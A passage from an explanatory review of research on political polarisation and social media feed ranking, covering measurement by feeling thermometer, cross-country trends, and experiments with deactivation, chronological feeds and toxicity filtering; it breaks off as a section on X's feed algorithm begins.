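# Polarisation and conflict on social media, and whether algorithms can reduce them

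## What polarisation is and how a feed decides what people see

Political polarisation is the division of a society into opposing camps. Political scientists have long studied it in parliaments and electorates, and as social media has grown they have also asked whether the platforms make it worse. Much of the suspicion falls on ranking algorithms, the software that picks which posts each user sees and in what order. Two groups of researchers study the problem, mostly separately. Mathematicians and computer scientists model how opinions spread over a network and look for changes to the network that would lower disagreement. Social scientists alter real users' feeds and then survey those users. The two groups often mean different things by "polarisation".

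### Polarisation, disagreement and conflict

*Opinion polarisation* is how widely people's opinions on an issue are spread around the average. *Affective polarisation* is how much more people dislike supporters of the other party than supporters of their own, whatever the two sides think about policy. Either can occur without the other. Two neighbours may get on well even though one wants higher taxes and the other wants lower. Another two may agree exactly about tax but vote for different parties and strongly dislike each other's party and anyone who supports it. A University of Arizona guide describes people like this, who hold nearly identical positions but still call each other untrustworthy or selfish.

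In the network models, *disagreement* means only the difference in opinion between directly connected people, summed over all connections. It therefore depends on who knows whom. Suppose half a village wants higher taxes and half wants lower. If the villagers befriend only people who share their view, disagreement is zero. If they then make friends across the divide, disagreement rises, but opinion polarisation stays the same because nobody has changed their mind.

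*Conflict* means hostile behaviour between groups, from online abuse to offline violence. Many people dislike their opponents all their lives without acting on it.

*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the computer science literature, describes polarisation as separation into camps with little middle ground. This differs from the spread of opinions around their average, though the two are easy to confuse. On a scale from 0 to 10, two equal camps at 2.5 and 7.5 have a smaller spread (a variance of 6.25) than opinions scattered evenly along the whole scale (8.3), but most people would call the two camps more divided.

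### Reading the feeling thermometer

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with the feeling thermometer, a survey question about how warmly people feel towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Interviewers for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, explain that 50 means neither warm nor cold. Researchers then subtract a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

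In countries with several parties, the gaps between a voter's rating of their own party and their ratings of its rivals have to be averaged. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) weights each rival party by its number of supporters. If a voter rates their own party 80, a large rival 40 and a small rival 60, the gaps are 40 and 20. If the large rival has three times as many supporters as the small one, the weighted average is 35.

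Experimenters report their results either in degrees or in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. The SD of the US gap in 1978 was 26.7 degrees, so an effect of 0.03 SD on that scale would be about 0.8 degrees. It would move a person from the middle of the population only to about the 51st percentile. But converting between the two units is risky because many experimenters give SDs for an index that combines the thermometer with other questions, such as how the respondent would feel about having an opponent as a friend.

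Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a field experiment on feeds, that polarisation has risen by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. A change to a feed that reduces polarisation by 2 degrees therefore offsets a little over three years of that rise. This comparison can overstate what short experiments achieve, because a survey taken straight after a treatment cannot show whether the effect lasts.

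### Where affective polarisation has risen

Boxell and colleagues collected 149 surveys from twelve developed democracies. The average US gap rose from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, an increase of 1.08 standard deviations based on the 1978 distribution. The US had the steepest upward trend in their main analysis, while six countries had downward trends.

| Country | Change in gap per year (degrees) | 95% interval | Surveys |
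|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 | 17 |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | −0.24 to 1.26 | 6 |
| France | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.53 | 6 |
| Denmark | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 12 |
| Canada | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.38 | 11 |
| New Zealand | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.46 | 10 |
| Japan | −0.03 | −0.73 to 0.67 | 6 |
| Australia | −0.05 | −0.28 to 0.17 | 10 |
| Britain | −0.11 | −0.78 to 0.56 | 9 |
| Norway | −0.15 | −0.34 to 0.05 | 10 |
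| Sweden | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 | 10 |
| Germany | −0.37 | −0.43 to −0.31 | 42 |

Only the US, Danish, Swedish and German trends differ clearly from zero. Question wording varied between countries and sometimes between years. Some countries' results also depend on which parties the researchers counted. The Canadian and Japanese trends changed sign when they counted only the two largest parties.

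After 2000, affective polarisation trended upward in every country studied except Britain and Germany. The rise coincided with the spread of the internet, but across countries its association with growth in the share of people getting news online was weak or negative. It was most closely associated with polarisation among politicians and growth in the non-white share of the population. Twelve countries are too few to establish a cause, and reading news online is only a rough proxy for time spent on ranked feeds. Still, any explanation that blames social media for the American rise must account for the different trends in countries with access to the same platforms.

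Americans have grown colder towards the opposing party without growing much warmer towards their own. According to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), an article on a political science website, the average rating of the opposite party in interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Ratings of people's own party barely moved. By contrast, *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (2025) cites earlier work on twenty Western democracies, where people gradually came to like their own party less and dislike other parties more between 1996 and 2017.

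It is much less certain that Americans' opinions have moved apart to the same degree. In *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) review the literature and find that researchers agree affective polarisation has grown but still disagree about opinion polarisation. They think the public remains moderate, with more divergence among strong partisans.

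The thermometer also has weaknesses. As Good Authority points out, the American survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party" afterwards, and people asked about a party seem to think of its leaders and activists, whom they like less than ordinary supporters. The new wording cannot explain most of the rise, since the gap averaged about 25 degrees in both the 1970s and the 1980s. People who fill in the survey themselves also rate the other party 6 to 8 points lower than people who face an interviewer. The pandemic stopped in-person interviews in 2020, so a few degrees of that year's gap may come from the change of method. A low rating shows a cool or unfavourable feeling, and other questions are needed to establish anything stronger, such as hatred.

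### Whether dislike of the other party damages democracy

Stray and colleagues accept disagreement as basic to democracy. They argue that it becomes harmful when it hardens into loyalty to one camp and hostility to the other, which lowers trust, makes compromise harder and can lead to political violence. The social part of this case is well supported. Druckman and colleagues cite studies in which partisans distrusted their opponents, avoided living or working with them, and discriminated against them. Good Authority raises a reasonable objection, asking whether it would be odd for voters not to cool towards the side they oppose, given that the American parties have offered increasingly different visions of the country.

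Whether affective polarisation weakens support for democratic norms is disputed. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) found that affectively polarised Americans were more likely to oppose norms such as checks and balances and the separation of powers. This was a correlation, from surveys taken during Donald Trump's first presidency. A person who believes the other party is dangerous may both dislike its supporters and want to bend the rules against it, without the dislike causing the wish to bend the rules. When Druckman and several co-authors later added data from the Biden years, the relationship was still statistically significant but very small.

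To test for a cause, researchers have to change how people feel and see what else changes. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, did this in five survey experiments with 12,341 people. Four of them used a trust game. One player receives money and may send part of it to a second player. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player, and believed that the first player belonged to the other party and had decided how much to send largely because of partisanship. The first player sent either a large share or nothing, three rounds in a row.

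Generous treatment in the game made people feel warmer towards the other party, by an amount equal to three decades of change in affective polarisation. They also became more comfortable with the idea of dealing with its supporters. But their support for democratic norms did not change, and neither did their loyalty to their own legislators, even when the experimenters showed them real votes in Congress that they disagreed with. A fifth experiment, which corrected people's misperceptions of the other party and asked them to think about a friend in it, also left support for democratic norms unchanged. The main limits are that the game was much better at reducing dislike than increasing it, and that the surveys measured only immediate effects, so decades of growing hostility could still do damage that a single friendly game does not undo.

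Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three interventions on 8,385 people and reached the conclusion in their title, *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*. In a much larger trial, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Of the treatments, 23 reduced animosity, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. The treatments that worked best on one outcome were generally not the ones that worked best on another. These results agree with Broockman and colleagues, but treatments that lowered animosity also tended to make people less willing to back undemocratic candidates from their own party. One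 plausible reason is that voters who can tolerate the other side winning have less need to excuse a rule-breaker on their own.

Two other studies challenge the null results. *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms*, a 2024 working paper, attributes them to poor measurement of antipathy and, using a new measure, finds that antipathy does undermine support for democratic fair play. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine countries in which researchers told some participants that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common and asked them to list three similarities. Where this worked, people warmed to their least-liked camp by 3 to 10 points. Across the pooled sample, participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic rights.

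Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that polarisation is dangerous, and compares the shift with the whole American increase of recent decades. That comparison greatly overstates the shift, because the US gap widened by about 29 degrees. The results also varied considerably between countries. The exercise had no detectable effect on democratic attitudes in the United States, and in Italy several attitudes moved the wrong way. The American null results may therefore not apply elsewhere, but most experiments on feeds use American participants. In those experiments, a narrower thermometer gap is good evidence that people feel less hostile, but weak evidence that their democratic attitudes have improved.

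### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms have far more posts than anyone will read, so a ranking system has to choose which ones to show. Broadly, it works in four steps.

A feed algorithm first collects a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, some from strangers. It then predicts how the user will react to each post, using records of what the user and similar people did before. These predictions are probabilities, such as a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. Next, it combines each post's probabilities into a single score, usually by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. Finally, it sorts the posts by score, highest first.

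Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the posts and the user's habits stay the same. In an invented example, a cousin's holiday photograph has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a post about a tax proposal has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 2, the photograph scores 0.22 and the tax post 0.13. If the platform's engineers raise the weight of a reply to 10, the photograph scores 0.30 and the tax post 0.45, so the tax post ranks higher.

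*Engagement-based ranking* scores posts by the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time they are predicted to get. Stray and colleagues describe it as central to the large platforms, and critics suspect that it favours hostile posts. A *chronological feed* shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without prediction or scoring. Designers can also keep the existing system and adjust its output by *down-ranking* a post (moving it lower without deleting it) or *up-ranking* it.

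Users also shape what they see by choosing whom to follow and what to open, so a narrow feed may reflect narrow tastes. The term *filter bubble* is best kept for narrowing caused by the algorithm's selection rather than the person's own choices. Wang and colleagues report mixed evidence on how common such bubbles are, and they stress the difference between what a system shows and what a user prefers. The two are hard to separate in a platform's records because users can click only on what they have been shown, and the system then uses those clicks to make its next predictions.

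## How ranking by engagement favours hostile posts

A platform's records show that a user replied to a post, but rarely why. A system that predicts replies counts "well said" and "you should be ashamed" alike. Critics of engagement-based ranking worry that this starts a loop in which angry replies to a post lead the system to show users more posts like it.

### From one angry reply to the next post

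Suppose a user who supports a new tax sees a post calling its supporters thieves, gets angry and replies. The system records the reply and raises its estimate of the chance that this user will reply to the next post like it, say from 4% to 6%. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, and the chance of a like stays at 5%, the next such post scores 0.65 instead of 0.45. It appears higher in the feed, where the user is more likely to see it and reply again. The author of the first post also notices that it drew far more replies than usual, and writes another like it.

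Platforms can favour hostile posts without anyone at the company intending it. They rank by engagement because it keeps people coming back. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that company experiments consistently find that people with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on a platform, and are more likely to still be using it much later, than people with chronological feeds. But in a 2018 note quoted in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that engagement rises on average as a post nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when people say afterwards that they dislike it.

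In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio modelled the loop mathematically, with users' behaviour altering the ranking and the ranking altering what users see next. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. This shows that such a loop is possible, but its strength on a real platform depends on what people react to, how the ranking uses those reactions and how the people posting respond.

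### Which posts people react to

Several observational studies have found that posts with more emotion, or more hostility towards the other party, get more engagement. One example is *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021). One explanation, from the psychologist William Brady and colleagues, is that people have evolved to pay special attention to moral and emotional information and to news of their own group, which helps them learn from others. A ranking system built to hold attention exploits this tendency.

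Evidence on whether negative posts get more engagement is mixed. For *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, Baranowski and co-authors coded 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries. Negative posts were less common than positive and neutral ones, but users shared them more. By contrast, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that in six countries negative news posts on Facebook attracted less engagement than other news posts, especially when they were about politics, although the pattern varied a lot between outlets. However, negative news is a poor measure of hostility, since a report of a flood is negative but attacks nobody.

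*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) measured engagement with posts on X (formerly Twitter) that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA). Before the experiment changed anyone's feed, users reshared 0.66% of the AAPA posts they saw, 0.67% of other political posts and 0.48% of non-political posts. They also liked AAPA posts less often than other political posts. Hostile posts may therefore get some of their engagement because they are political rather than because they are hostile. But these figures cover likes and reshares, which people mostly give to posts they approve of, while the loop described above depends on replies.

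### What Twitter's ranking selected

Most of the observational studies also cannot show whether a user's feed is full of angry posts because of the ranking or because the user chose to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by comparing two feeds for the same person.

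In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed, covering the page so the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the first ten tweets from the user's chronological feed as a baseline. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to political opponents and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

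The ranking amplified anger more than any other emotion. The political tweets it selected expressed 0.75 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed and 0.24 SD more hostility towards opponents. They also left readers 0.37 SD angrier. Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side after the ranked tweets and 0.08 SD better about their own. The researchers got similar results for what the tweets expressed when they used ratings from GPT-4, a language model, instead of the participants' ratings.

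About 46% of the political tweets in the ranked feed were hostile to opponents, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Ranking made the feed more hostile, but much of the hostility already came from accounts that users had chosen to follow. About 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, which is the opposite of what a filter bubble would produce.

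Users rated the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 SD), but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to what people want, because they can spend longer on a feed whose political content they would rather not see.

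Ranking posts by what people say they want can still leave attacks on the other side in their feeds. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of roughly twenty they had rated. The new feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Choosing the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted reduced hostility much further, without showing people more posts from their own side. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

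The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole, and people don't normally use Twitter by rating twenty tweets one by one. A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people find accounts to follow through the ranked feed, so past ranking has already shaped it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* mentions two studies in which chronological feeds had a larger share of low-quality posts than ranked feeds, though in both cases the platform had added measures of quality to its engagement ranking.

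### Replies and the values people say they hold

The Twitter audit compared the posts the ranking selected with those people wanted, but did not establish which of their reactions caused the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined those reactions in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant filled in a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected the posts available from accounts the participant followed, along with the "For You" feed that X's algorithm assembled. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

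From this the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed, and compared that ranking of values with each participant's own. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well (0.30), with no difference between the parties. The values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15).

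| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went on average to posts that ran slightly against theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they object to, and the algorithm counts their replies as interest and shows them more such posts. Republicans would have less to argue with, because the most popular posts on the platform tend to express values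 closer to theirs.

This fits the loop well, but the study cannot show that replies caused the mismatch, because the researchers only observed behaviour. An algorithm that favoured conservative posts for some unrelated reason would also fit Democrats' values worse than Republicans'. The evidence on reactions is thin too, since it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and 6.8% of those reactions would be about 65 replies. The researchers call for a larger test that can establish cause.

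The algorithm amplified posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. A feed like this can clash with someone's values without showing them hostile posts, since a post praising tradition may be perfectly friendly. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, goes beyond the data when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. That might be true of Democrats' replies, but users from both parties were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with.

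### What happens to use when toxic posts disappear

If hostile posts hold people's attention, removing them should make people use a platform less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube without the companies' help. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from about half of them for six weeks. It hid anything that a classifier scored above 0.3, meaning that roughly three in ten people would call the comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The text usually vanished in under half a second, and the researchers did not tell participants what the extension was for.

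It hid 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube fell by 7%. Twitter users opened the site less often, but their total time there did not clearly change. People saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites such as Reddit, so much of the lost time may have moved there. If only one company hid toxic posts, its users could spend more of their time on rival sites.

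In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts, but not to read profane ones. The researchers take this to mean that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that people don't necessarily enjoy what they click on.

Much larger trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, found no such effect on use. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials with 100,000 users each. The first hid comments only after someone reported them, and reduced views of offensive comments by 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial changed how often people visited, how much they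 read or how they posted, though both were large enough to detect very small changes.

These results can be reconciled because Nextdoor users, who join under their real names and addresses, saw little offensive material to begin with. In the first trial they viewed about two reported comments a month, out of more than 300 comments. The second trial also set a much higher threshold for hiding a post, a score of 0.7 on a similar scale. Removing nearly all of such rare material may make no difference, whereas the browser extension removed about one item in fifteen for heavy users of more quarrelsome platforms. Even there, the effects on use were modest. Toxic content seems to bring large platforms some extra attention, but people would not abandon them without it.

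### How authors adapt

All of these studies take the supply of posts more or less as given. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this overlooks an important part of the problem. As people learn which messages ranking rewards, the posts available to everyone change over time. This would also affect people who use a chronological feed, because they read the same authors.

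The best-known evidence comes from Facebook, which changed its ranking in 2018, saying that it wanted people to interact more with friends and family. The new ranking gave heavy weight to reshared posts, and staff wrote in memos obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021) that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The newspaper also found that publishers and political parties were turning their posts towards outrage because it brought in comments and reactions (quoted in Goddard, 2021, *How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity*). European parties complained to Facebook that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook" and led them into more extreme policy positions, according to a 2019 internal report quoted in CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them*.

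The parties' admission that they became nastier is striking because parties rarely volunteer this. But it also lets them blame Facebook for their own choices, and nobody compared them with similar parties unaffected by the ranking change. Parties in twelve countries posted more negative and dramatic material in the 2019 European campaign than in 2014, but a lot besides Facebook's ranking changed in those five years.

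If authors write hostile posts because they are rewarded for them, they should write fewer when the rewards stop. Facebook at first gave the angry-face reaction a weight of five in its ranking, then lowered it in stages to zero by October 2020. A year later, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Confederation, a party with 11 seats in Poland's parliament and the largest Facebook following of any Polish party, had not noticed much of an impact. This is one party's impression, and angry comments and reshares could still raise a post's ranking. In 2021 Facebook also stopped raising political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. Counting the same parties' hostile posts before and after that change would be a much better test than relying on their recollections.

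A feed can also become more political without any author changing tone. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed between 2012 and 2023. They found that the 2018 change sharply increased the political share of these posts, mainly by reducing the number of non-political ones. They could not see the users' ranked feeds, so the figures describe the posts available to users, not the posts they saw. Still, the findings suggest that a rise in political content does not always mean authors had learnt to write it.

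The experiment that hid toxic posts offers firmer evidence about ordinary users. Participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call this contagion, meaning that people write more rudely after reading rude posts. The Nextdoor trials found no such change. In an experiment on an Indian video platform, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users shared fewer toxic posts when they saw fewer, but mostly because they looked at fewer posts altogether.

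Learning through rewards differs from contagion because an author who reads nothing hostile could still learn that hostile posts attract engagement. The evidence for such learning comes mainly from research on misinformation. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) describe how users quickly learn from likes to share attention-grabbing material even when it is inaccurate, and report that rewarding accuracy reduces misinformation while maintaining engagement. People probably learn to be hostile in the same way, but this is an inference from research on a different kind of content.

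### From what people see to what they feel

There is good evidence that ranking increased exposure to hostile posts on Twitter in 2023, but it is much harder to say whether this exposure makes people dislike their opponents more in general. Participants in the Twitter audit reported how they felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, so their answers cannot show whether the feeling lasted. Some readers may also have already disliked the other party so much that another insult would not increase their dislike.

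Researchers have tested this more directly by switching people to chronological feeds for weeks or months, and on Facebook and Instagram they found no significant change in affective polarisation. Those experiments measure the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. The people whom participants follow still write for an audience with ranked feeds, so if ranking causes harm by changing what people write, both groups in the experiment still see the resulting posts.

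## What changes when people leave a platform or switch its algorithm off

If social media makes people more hostile to their opponents, those who stop using it should become less hostile. Researchers have tested this by paying people to deactivate their accounts. In other experiments, people stayed on the platform but got a chronological feed, which helps separate the effect of ranking from the platform's other effects.

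### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,897 Facebook users through adverts and paid a random group of them to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They measured affective polarisation and *issue polarisation*, which in these experiments means how far a person's policy views lean towards their own party's side. Leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 SD. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 SD, too little to distinguish from chance. The experiment is decent evidence that Facebook pushed the two parties' supporters apart on policy, but weak evidence that it made them dislike each other more.

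A much larger experiment followed at the next presidential election, in a project that academics ran jointly with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before election day. The rest were offered $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. Both groups were given time off to make their experiences more alike, so that people in one group would be less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison covers the remaining five weeks, when roughly 15 to 20% of the $150 group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the $25 group.

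The measure of affective polarisation combined three gaps between people's views of their own party and the other one: how favourably they saw its supporters, how favourably they saw its candidates, and how smart they thought its people were. Leaving Facebook reduced this measure by 0.031 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.030 SD. The 95% interval for Facebook ran from −0.062 to almost exactly zero. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for significance once they corrected for the chance of false positives from testing many outcomes. If the Facebook effect is real, it would offset about a year and a half of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation, which the researchers estimated at 0.021 SD a year.

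Issue polarisation did not change detectably on either platform, so the 2018 finding did not recur. The results rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that political news from other sources may have outweighed the effect during a presidential campaign, or that the results differed because of the issues they chose.

In their results for separate groups, issue polarisation rose among strong Democrats who left Facebook and fell, though not significantly, among strong Republicans who did. Another possibility, then, is that leaving Facebook moved both parties' supporters slightly towards Democratic positions. Such a shift would barely change the measured distance between the parties, because one side moves away from the middle as the other moves towards it.

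People who left one platform spent some of the freed time on others. Those who gave up Facebook used other social media apps, including Instagram, for about ten more minutes a day and news apps for about one more. This replaced roughly a quarter of the time the comparison group spent on the Facebook app. Those who gave up Instagram replaced more than half. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving one platform while keeping the rest, which may be smaller than the effect of leaving them all.

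Leaving also had drawbacks. People who gave up Facebook knew less about recent news, by about 0.10 SD, and participated less in politics, mainly because they signed fewer petitions and posted less about politics online. They also seemed to believe less misinformation, but this result did not pass the threshold either.

Only people willing to give up their accounts for money could take part in the experiment, and everyone they knew stayed on the platform. Researchers have run a similar experiment in Bosnia, where the hostility is between ethnic groups.

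### Chronological feeds and feeds without reshares

The same project included two experiments that changed Facebook users' feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), they kept Facebook's ranking but removed all reshared posts.

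Both changes greatly affected what people saw. The table gives shares of all posts in participants' Facebook feeds. Its figures come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) and from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by the Center for Social Media and Politics, one of the centres that led the project. In the last two rows, the figures for the altered feeds are calculated from the percentage changes that the researchers reported.

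| Posts on Facebook | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Ranked feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| From politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| About politics | 13.5% | 15.6% | about 11% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

The chronological feed also cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, from 3.2% of the feed, but did not reduce them on Instagram. Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook each day than those who kept the ranked feed (37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). Removing reshares had a much smaller effect on time spent, but it cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about current events.

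Neither switching off algorithmic ranking nor removing reshared posts significantly altered affective or issue polarisation. In a Princeton SPIA (2023) news article, Guess concludes that ranking and resharing substantially shape what people experience on the platforms, but that there is limited evidence that this affects their politics elsewhere.

The chronological feed is an imperfect test of whether hostile posts cause hostility, because it changed several things at once. It removed 43% of uncivil posts, which might make people less hostile, but it added political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, which might make them more hostile. These effects could have cancelled out. Uncivil posts also made up only 3.2% of the feed to begin with, so the change removed about one post in seventy.

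The project's other experiments altered one kind of content at a time and also found no effect on polarisation or related attitudes. One cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Another, described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks. A third, reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months and had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. The extra untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed are therefore unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from its greater civility.

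### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

During these experiments, Meta altered the normal Facebook ranking that the comparison group was supposed to have. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

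To estimate the effect of the emergency measures, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of views of news links. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, a period that overlaps with a little over half of the chronological-feed experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures had reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap under normal ranking would have been about 22%. This correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, most of the measures' exact dates are secret, and a surge in election misinformation may have affected the figures.

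Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat inadequate because the ranking used for comparison changed partway through the study and readers did not know. Bagchi and colleagues are right that the paper cannot show that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

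The objection is weaker against the findings on polarisation. Emergency measures might have made the ranked feed milder than usual, which would shrink any difference between the two groups' attitudes. But the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, the last day of the deactivation experiment, so it cannot explain why people who had been off Facebook for the previous five weeks felt much the same about the other party as people who had stayed.

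Relying on a company's cooperation also creates a wider problem. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could adjust its ranking to look better while researchers are studying it, and they want companies to disclose major changes. Meta could not block publication of the project's results, and academics had the final say over the analysis. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

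### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

On X, users can choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could therefore run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They also switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, which the Meta researchers had not done.

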